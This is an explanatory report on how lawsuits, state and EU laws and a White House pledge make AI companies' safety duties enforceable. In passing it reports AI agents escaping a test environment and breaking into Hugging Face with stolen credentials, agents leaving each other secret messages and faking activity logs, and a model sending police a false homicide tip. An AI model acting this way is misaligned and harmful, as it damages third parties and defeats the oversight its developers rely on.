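# How Lawsuits and Regulatory Investigations Affect the Enforceable Safety Obligations of AI Companies

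## What makes an AI safety obligation enforceable?

An AI safety obligation is a company's duty to find, limit or report the dangers of the AI systems it builds or sells. Legislatures have written some of these duties into law. Many others began as voluntary commitments, safety promises that no law requires, such as a policy on a company's website or a pledge that its chief executive signs beside a head of government. These promises come mainly from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Frontier developers include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. They commonly publish a safety framework, a document explaining how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its models.

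In July 2026, AI agents (programs that use a model and software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment at OpenAI. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). Concern about this and similar incidents led to a White House meeting on 29 September, where six AI companies signed a safety pledge that specifies no penalty. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, asking a judge for binding orders and money.

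### Four requirements

A court can enforce an obligation only if a party owes it, its requirements are definite enough to breach, a person or body is entitled to act on a breach, and a remedy is available.

The party bound by a safety obligation is usually a company, but large AI businesses consist of several legal entities, and a plaintiff has to name the right ones. California's suit against OpenAI names two, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). An executive's signature can commit a company only if the executive signs on its behalf rather than to express a personal belief.

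An obligation has definite content if an outsider could tell from the facts whether the company had kept it. A promise to "take safety seriously" is too vague, because almost any conduct is compatible with it. If a company instead promises not to release a model until a named laboratory has tested it, an outsider can check whether the test took place before the release. Most published safety commitments fall between these two examples.

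Whether an obligation is enforceable depends as much on who can act on a breach as on the wording, and often few parties have that right. Some statutes allow only an attorney general or a regulator to enforce them. Others also include a private right of action, which lets people outside government sue. Where neither form of enforcement exists, a company can break a clear promise without being held liable in court.

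Remedies serve different purposes. Damages compensate someone who was harmed. A civil penalty is money a company pays the government for breaking a law, without a criminal conviction. An injunction orders the company to do something or stop doing it, and disobeying it is contempt of court. California has asked for court orders, $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant, restitution, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged conduct.

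### The White House accord

The pledge of 29 September carries the title Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Its other name is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term that President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies on the same day to use in place of "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists six company signers: the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang) and Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Trump signed too. The text fits on one page, with a second for the signatures, and it describes four layers of controls and audits:

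1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer means it to) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
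3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The accord meets the first requirement fairly well. Its closing lines, as quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), commit "each of our companies", so the signers were speaking for their companies as well as themselves.

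An outsider could check the third and fourth layers at least in part, by asking whether a company has hired an outside evaluator and whether its board has set up a committee. But the accounts of the text mention no deadline, audit standard or duty to publish the results. The first two layers are harder to check because they depend on controls working "as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Press reports also differ on how binding the document is. Webindia123 wrote that it "mandates" the four layers, while *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says it "urged" companies to adopt them. The accord's most concrete wording is about models that hack other systems, which had already happened at three of the signing companies. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases of models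 reaching beyond their test environments.

The accord lacks the other two requirements. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Asked about misuse of frontier models, Trump listed the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball observed that the list left out the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer-protection law. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but the accord does not create one.

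Trump called the agreement "morally binding", which accurately describes the source of its force. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports his explanation that the companies would suffer if something went wrong and would therefore police each other. That is a prediction about reputation and business interest. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, more plainly called the document a statement of principles containing voluntary commitments.

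Even a penalty clause would have needed a legal basis. Civil penalties on private companies ordinarily come from statutes, and a president cannot create one by signing a joint declaration. Congress had reached an impasse on AI safety legislation, which Trump continued to oppose. Contract law offers little help either, because a contract normally requires an exchange between identifiable parties, and the companies made their promise to the public at large and received nothing definite in return.

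The accord states that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that the companies will carry them out whether or not the law requires it. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the danger. Companies have continued to sign pledges. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) reports that in early December Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the signers of the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles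 for "responsible development" that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III.

### How a promise acquires legal force

A voluntary commitment can still have legal consequences, but only if something outside the promise supplies the missing requirements. This happens in five main ways.

The most direct way to make a safety obligation enforceable is a statute that requires a company to publish a safety framework and follow it. California's frontier AI law works this way. The company still writes much of the framework, but the legislature decides who may enforce it and sets the penalty for a breach. One weakness is that companies have a reason to promise less, because they must do whatever they promise.

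Consumer-protection law forbids deception, which means a statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choices. It does not require any particular safeguard, so a company is free to forgo outside audits, but it may be liable if it advertises audits it does not have. The White House accord could be subject to this kind of claim, since its signers presented it as a way to give customers and the public confidence. A claimant would still have to show that a particular statement was false or misleading, which is hard to do with a phrase like "robust internal controls".

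A company can be liable for negligence without having made a promise, if it fell below the standard of care, the level of caution the law expects, and so caused harm. The injured person sues, and the usual remedy is damages. Safety policies serve as evidence. A company whose framework describes a danger in detail will find it difficult to argue later that nobody could have foreseen it, and a precaution that several competitors have adopted begins to look like ordinary prudence. But a negligence claim generally requires an injury, so nobody can claim damages for a near miss.

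A promise can also become enforceable through a settlement or a court order. A company's settlement with a regulator may take the form of a consent order, which has the force of an order, so later breaches carry penalties. The parties or the judge can make the terms as exact as they choose, such as a named auditor, a date, or a report every six months. This may be the most likely way for a pledge as loose as the White House accord to become precise, because someone has to add numbers and deadlines before anyone can supervise it.

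Under corporate and securities law, directors owe duties to the company, investors can sue over misleading statements that affected their share price, and a body with a charitable purpose may have to answer for abandoning it. In its prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and cited uncertainty about which laws apply to harm from chatbots. Such warnings protect a company against the complaint that it hid a risk, but they offer less protection if it tells investors that a safeguard works while its own staff report that it does not. Securities law covers only financial loss, so members of the public endangered by an unsafe system have no claim under it.

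Some suits include claims that don't depend on safety promises. California's case rests partly on public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, which a government can sue to end. A separate class action over the Hugging Face break-in alleges a violation of California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. Duball reports that the plaintiffs also reject in advance the defence that the agents acted autonomously.

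### Investigation, complaint, settlement, judgment

News reports often run these four stages together, although they support very different conclusions.

An authority can open an investigation without proof of wrongdoing, and many investigations end without any charge. Investigations matter because they let the authority compel answers through an investigative subpoena, a government demand for documents or testimony before any lawsuit exists. Bonta's office announced its investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and served a subpoena on 30 September, the day after the signing at the White House.

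A complaint opens a lawsuit by setting out one side's account of the facts and the laws it says the other side broke. Huo (2026) reported for NPR, in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, that by November Bonta had moved from asking questions to asserting that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack. No court has yet decided between these accounts.

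Not everything in a complaint is in dispute, though. OpenAI acknowledged in a report of 26 August that its experimental models had bypassed controls and compromised Hugging Face's systems. The company can admit this while denying that it broke any law. Early in a case, a defendant may ask the judge to dismiss it by arguing that the defendant would not be liable even if every allegation were true. A judge who refuses has found the legal theory workable but has not decided whether the allegations are true.

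A settlement ends a dispute by agreement. The company often admits no wrongdoing and may pay as much to avoid the cost and risk of a trial as because it was at fault, so a settlement is weak evidence that the company did anything wrong. It can still restrict the company's future conduct, sometimes more tightly than a verdict would, but its terms bind only the parties that agreed to them.

Only a judgment settles who wins in law, and the court's reasons for it also matter. A court that rejects a suit because the plaintiff filed too late has not decided whether the defendant behaved well. In most civil trials, the plaintiff has to show that its claims are more likely true than not, a lower bar than in criminal cases. Either side may appeal, and an appeal court's ruling can bind other courts, unlike a trial court's.

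The main proceedings stand at different points along this path. The table gives the latest firm milestone for each.

| Who brought it | Against whom | Legal basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC | Unfair Competition Law; public nuisance | Complaint filed 16 November 2026; no judgment |
| Private plaintiffs, in a class action | OpenAI | California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act | Complaint filed by the end of September 2026 |
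| Federal Trade Commission | Seven companies with companion chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies | Power to demand reports under section 6(b) of the FTC Act | Inquiry opened September 2025; the orders accuse no company of a violation |
| Families of chatbot users who died or came to harm | Character Technologies and Google; in other suits, OpenAI | Mainly negligence and product liability | Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several suits; the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI dates from August 2025 |
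| Elon Musk | OpenAI, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, and Microsoft | Breach of charitable trust, among other claims | Filed in federal court in 2024; went to trial in 2026 |

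## Which US statutes turn published safety plans into legal duties?

In September 2025 California became the first state to require large AI developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. Congress has passed no equivalent, and the White House has tried to discourage the states from acting at all.

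### What SB 53 requires

Coverage under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) depends first on computing power. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. A company that has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer, and the heaviest duties apply only to that group.

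Those duties concern catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore excludes harm that a chatbot does to a single user, however serious.

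A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

- national and international standards and industry best practice
- the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- the safeguards that follow when a model reaches a threshold
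- review of the assessments and safeguards before release or extensive internal use
- the use of outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updates to the framework itself
- the security of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- critical safety incidents and the response to them
- internal governance to make sure that the company carries all this out
- risks from the company's own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight

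The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises the risk assessments it made under the framework, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

A separate rule forbids any frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also forbids large frontier developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. A company can limit its duties under its framework by how it words the framework, but it cannot limit this rule that way. Even a press statement that it complies with SB 53 can be challenged.

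Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control, or theft of or tampering with model weights, if it leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

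The Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A break-in at a software company does not ordinarily injure anyone or destroy a billion dollars of property, so most of the definition was unlikely to apply. It is less clear whether the part on deception applied. Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The agents did this during a test of hacking skill, which is arguably not an evaluation designed to elicit deception. The state would still have needed to find that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

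This narrow scope came partly from late amendments that confined some categories of incident to those causing actual harm, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that the attack would have been covered by SB 1047, his earlier and stricter bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported in August that OpenAI had asked the state to toughen SB 53, which the company once opposed.

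Penalties scale with severity up to $1 million per violation, a maximum that the same late amendments cut from $10 million. Only the attorney general may sue for them. Customers, competitors and people harmed by a model have no claim under these provisions, although an employee whom a developer punishes for raising safety concerns can sue under a separate part of the Act. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. Smaller ones must still report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but they face no civil penalty under SB 53 if they fail to. The Act leaves other state laws in place, so an attorney general who considers the penalty too small or the definitions too narrow can look for another legal basis.

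### The company writes the rule

SB 53 differs from most safety regulation, in which a legislature or agency writes the standard and companies have to meet it. Under SB 53, the legislature chose the ten subjects, each company decides what to promise on them, and the state can punish a company for breaking its promise. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit AI watchdog, said of the companies in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

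There are good reasons to let AI companies design their own precautions, as SB 53 does. The companies hold most of the technical knowledge, and the law uses their disclosures to inform later legislation. A detailed statute passed in 2024 would probably have needed rewriting by now. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), says that lawmakers who act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait leave the public exposed. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* is more sceptical of regulation but reaches a similar view, because the field still lacks agreed standards for dangerous behaviour.

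The state has few ways to check whether companies comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the Act secures only "disclosure of intentions". The public cannot easily check compliance either, because incident reports and the companies' summaries of internal risk are exempt from California's public-records law. The emergency office will publish an anonymised summary of incidents each year, starting in 2027. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear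 to date if anyone is actually complying".

The design also rewards vague promises, as an episode at xAI from before the law took effect shows. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written by Gallagher for the Midas Project, reports that xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. The company answered that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Anyone could see the discrepancy because xAI had named a test and a number. If it had promised only "acceptable" honesty, outsiders would have had no standard to check the model against. Once breaking such promises carries penalties, a company's lawyers have good reason to prefer the looser wording.

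OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 as its SB 53 framework, contains a good deal of loose language. OpenAI estimates risks with its tiers "where appropriate and practicable". Whether a model has crossed a threshold reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The tiers for loss of control, except those for AI that improves itself, "remain exploratory and may evolve substantially". The framework has one firm rule: OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, so a prosecutor would have to show that the company had ignored its own judgment.

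Some of this caution is honest, because nobody yet has a settled way to measure whether a model could escape human control, and a precise number might give false comfort. But an outsider can't tell scientific uncertainty from legal self-protection, since both lead to the same wording.

Anthropic took a different course, according to Gallagher. It had endorsed SB 53 and already had a Responsible Scaling Policy, a detailed voluntary commitment with conditions for pausing development, but it did not submit that policy to comply with the law. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher says defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. In February 2026 the company also dropped the pause from the voluntary policy. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said it could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing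 ahead". Gallagher works for an organisation that campaigns against such retreats, which influenced the choice of examples, but both documents exist, and Anthropic can be penalised only for breaching the less detailed one.

### The first public test: GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project made the first prominent accusation under SB 53, against OpenAI, about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman announced that it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal system for classifying dangerous capabilities. Nolan (2026) describes both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

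OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against misalignment for a model with high cybersecurity risk, in case it deceived its developers, sabotaged safety research or hid what it could do. The Midas Project argued that the model OpenAI released had reached this category and that the company did not appear to have put the safeguards in place beforehand. This omission would violate SB 53, the group argued, because the law obliges a large developer to comply with its framework. Gallagher adds that OpenAI wrote of "activating associated safeguards" in the introduction to its safety report but acknowledged on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

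OpenAI replied that its critics had misread the framework. In the safety report released with the model, it said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in proxy tests, and the company's Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the finding, so on this reading no duty arose. OpenAI called the framework's original wording "ambiguous" and said the report clarified what the company had meant.

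The dispute was therefore over whether the requirement had one condition or two. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the text was clear: "From reading the relevant docs … it doesn't look ambiguous to me." Two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, agreed, Gallagher reports. The Midas Project also disputed the second condition on the facts. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and its previous, weaker model had already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks on its own.

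OpenAI's position would let a developer fit the rule to the model by settling what its framework means in the same document that announces a release. SB 53 offers a more orderly route, since a company may change its framework at any time as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI would have had a much stronger defence if it had openly added the autonomy condition before the release. However, the Act does not specify which version binds the company between an internal change and its publication.

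Attorney General Rob Bonta took almost no public action. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI transparency, but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No judge has therefore decided whose reading of the framework controls. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and a similar approach here would hold the company responsible for its loose wording. The opposing argument is that a civil penalty is a punishment, and courts hesitate to punish someone under an unclear rule. How much of SB 53 is enforceable will depend on which principle courts adopt, and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute would have been a clear test.

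The question arose again in July, when Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal use. By then the agents had broken into Hugging Face from inside OpenAI's test environment. The break-in makes the missing precaution look less like a technicality, but it does not prove a violation in February, since the two episodes involved different systems.

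In September the Midas Project made a second set of allegations, counting at least three violations during the year. OpenAI's new framework divides risks into four categories and defines three tiers for each except harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. Forlini reported that the company had since released a preview of GPT-5.6, then GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a tier for any of them in any category. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which does not cover loss of control. OpenAI said that it was "confident" in its compliance, that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices align with the law.

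This allegation looks stronger than the first, because it rests on the Act as well as on what OpenAI chose to write. The Act requires developers to summarise in the transparency report the assessments they made under their frameworks. If OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra for loss of control under the May document, it had to publish a summary. If it made no such assessment, it has to explain why it wrote in that document that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. OpenAI can cite the phrase "where appropriate and practicable" to defend itself on the tiers, but that defence is weaker when a whole category of risk is at issue.

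### New York and Illinois

The New York legislature first passed a tougher version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) dates the final version to 27 March 2026 and finds that it closely tracks California's SB 53. Among other changes, lawmakers defined large developers by revenue instead of computing power, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

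New York's RAISE Act differs from California's law mainly in speed, giving developers 72 hours to disclose an incident, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act also creates a dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services with power to make rules. California has no such office. Davis Polk, a law firm, says the office and the state attorney general share enforcement, and Mondaq, a legal news service, lists the reduced penalties.

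| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation; $3 million for repeat violations |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general |
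| Rulemaking | Limited, for example on accepting federal reporting standards | General authority for the new office |

The power to make rules may matter more than the higher penalty. An agency that can require a framework to contain certain information can push companies away from empty wording without new legislation. New York's office has not yet written any rules, so it is impossible to know how far it will go.

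Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 and sets rules for auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither California nor New York requires such audits. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which only the Illinois attorney general can seek.

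An auditor with access to a company's records could have established which safeguards OpenAI applied to GPT-5.3-Codex. But *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) says the auditors will test companies against the companies' own standards. Gallagher objects that a company with an undemanding framework will pass. Audits provide a check on whether companies keep their promises, but they do nothing to strengthen weak promises.

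### The federal position

The closest thing to a federal duty came from a press statement. In October 2026 Anthropic told the government that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website during testing. An Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump had set up to oversee AI policy, responded that all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full text of the statement.

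The statement cites no statute, regulation or executive order. It rests on the government's responsibility for national security, a "critical national security obligation", and a memorandum of understanding with the frontier laboratories, probably a reference to the accord of 29 September. The statement only partly meets the four requirements for an enforceable obligation. The companies know that the demand applies to them, but it does not define an incident, sets no deadline beyond "immediately", and, like the accord, specifies no penalty, a gap that Curi and colleagues pointed out.

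Companies may well comply anyway. The force's co-chairs include Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, so the officials making the request control investigations and contracts that the companies care about. But because this pressure depends on officials' discretion, an administration could apply the statement strictly to one company and overlook another. A court could not order a company to obey it.

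The follow-up has been mixed. The task force has a charter and first met in mid-October (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). At that meeting, it gave Michael the job of designing a process for laboratories to report incidents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies published voluntary practices for incident response. The task force has also urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software company Emergent. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

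Congress could supply the missing authority. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would require developers to submit advanced models to a Department of Energy evaluation programme before release. On 20 March 2026, the White House released legislative recommendations that, according to Gallagher, would instead override state AI laws without any federal requirement for safety frameworks, independent verification or minimum standards.

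Federal law can displace conflicting state law, a rule called preemption. In Congress, a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that sought to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP. Mondaq instead says the Federal Trade Commission would bring the legal challenges. The likely arguments, it says, are that the state laws interfere with interstate commerce, that federal regulation preempts them, and that they violate the First Amendment.

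An executive order can direct federal lawyers to ask a court to strike down a state statute, but it cannot repeal the statute itself. Each argument for striking down SB 53 has a weakness. Preemption generally requires a federal law that conflicts with the state law, and there is hardly any federal law on frontier safety. The commerce argument is harder to make because SB 53 treats Californian and out-of-state developers alike. The free-speech argument is probably the most serious because SB 53 compels companies to publish, though courts have long accepted many kinds of compulsory factual disclosure by businesses. California was still working out how to implement the Act in November 2026, when Ziosi published recommendations for doing so.

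### One national rule or several state ones

Companies and some members of Congress argue for a single federal standard. A developer releases the same model in every state at once, so California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident helps it little if New York requires a report of the same incident within 72 hours. Ro Khanna, a California congressman who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he did not regret opposing it and that regulation works better at the federal level. The federal government also holds some of the relevant knowledge. OpenAI notes in its framework that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons risks outside a classified setting. State officials have no routine access to such settings.

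Inconsistency between the state laws is less of a problem than it was, however. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, and Illinois built on both. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three statutes as "essentially a national framework". A company that meets the shortest deadline and the strictest audit rule will mostly satisfy all three. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further examples. The laws could diverge again as New York makes rules and other states add requirements, which would make a national standard more valuable.

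The better argument for not preempting state laws for now is timing. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed federal framework that combined preemption with evaluations, whistleblower protection and liability. Preemption takes effect as soon as it becomes law, while developing evaluation methods and training staff takes years. The institute warned of a period in which "operative state law is gone and the federal regime cannot yet function". The White House recommendations include no federal regime, so they would make that gap permanent.

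A federal statute could avoid this by setting a minimum and letting states go further, or by overriding state law only once a federal agency is ready to enforce. Adopting SB 53's requirements as the national maximum would be the worst of the plausible compromises. Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. That maximum would also block the Illinois audits before the first one takes place.

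SB 53 allows California's emergency office to designate a federal law, regulation or even guidance document as a substitute for the state's incident-reporting rules, if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard then violates California law if it fails to meet that standard. New York's new office can also approve federal alternatives. If Michael's process produces a written document with definitions and deadlines, California could supply the penalty that the White House left out, at least for large developers that opt in.

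## What can regulators outside the United States require?

The European Union can order a company to take an AI model off the market, a power that California's SB 53 gives no one. But by early December 2026, the EU had sent model developers only requests for information. Regulators in Britain, Ireland and Italy have applied older laws on online platforms and personal data to AI companies. When an OpenAI agent broke into a government portal, Australia had no law written for that situation.

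### Duties for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. All providers of these models must, among other things, keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. The Act imposes heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning that the models' capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53.

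Article 55 requires providers of these models to:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from its development, sale or use
- track serious incidents and report them to the authorities without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Act itself imposes the duty to reduce risk, so a company cannot weaken that duty by publishing a vaguer document, as it can under SB 53. But the Act does not define how much reduction is enough.

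### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies some of the missing detail. Independent experts wrote it in a process run by the European Commission, the EU's executive. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

No company has to sign the Code. A company that signs can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, and one that doesn't must find another way to demonstrate it. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that regulators now expect companies to have chosen between these options. When the Code appeared, Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but the duties in Article 55 applied to both.

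By signing the Code, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). The Code requires signatories to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure caused by their model within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach involving it within five days, counted from when they learn of the model's involvement.

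The Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, but OpenAI notified the EU of it under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. But Soares reports that the company filed no report about an incident in May, when its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The European Commission has acknowledged that the Act required a report.

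Like SB 53, the Code has the weakness that each signatory defines its own risk tiers and decides which risks are acceptable. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), The Future Society and other groups complain that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including claims about computing power and test results.

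### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office, a department of the Commission, enforces these rules. Its enforcement powers all began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, in some cases to December 2027, but left this date alone. The powers run from mild to severe:

1. **Information request.** Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can demand a company's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request sets a deadline and warns of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
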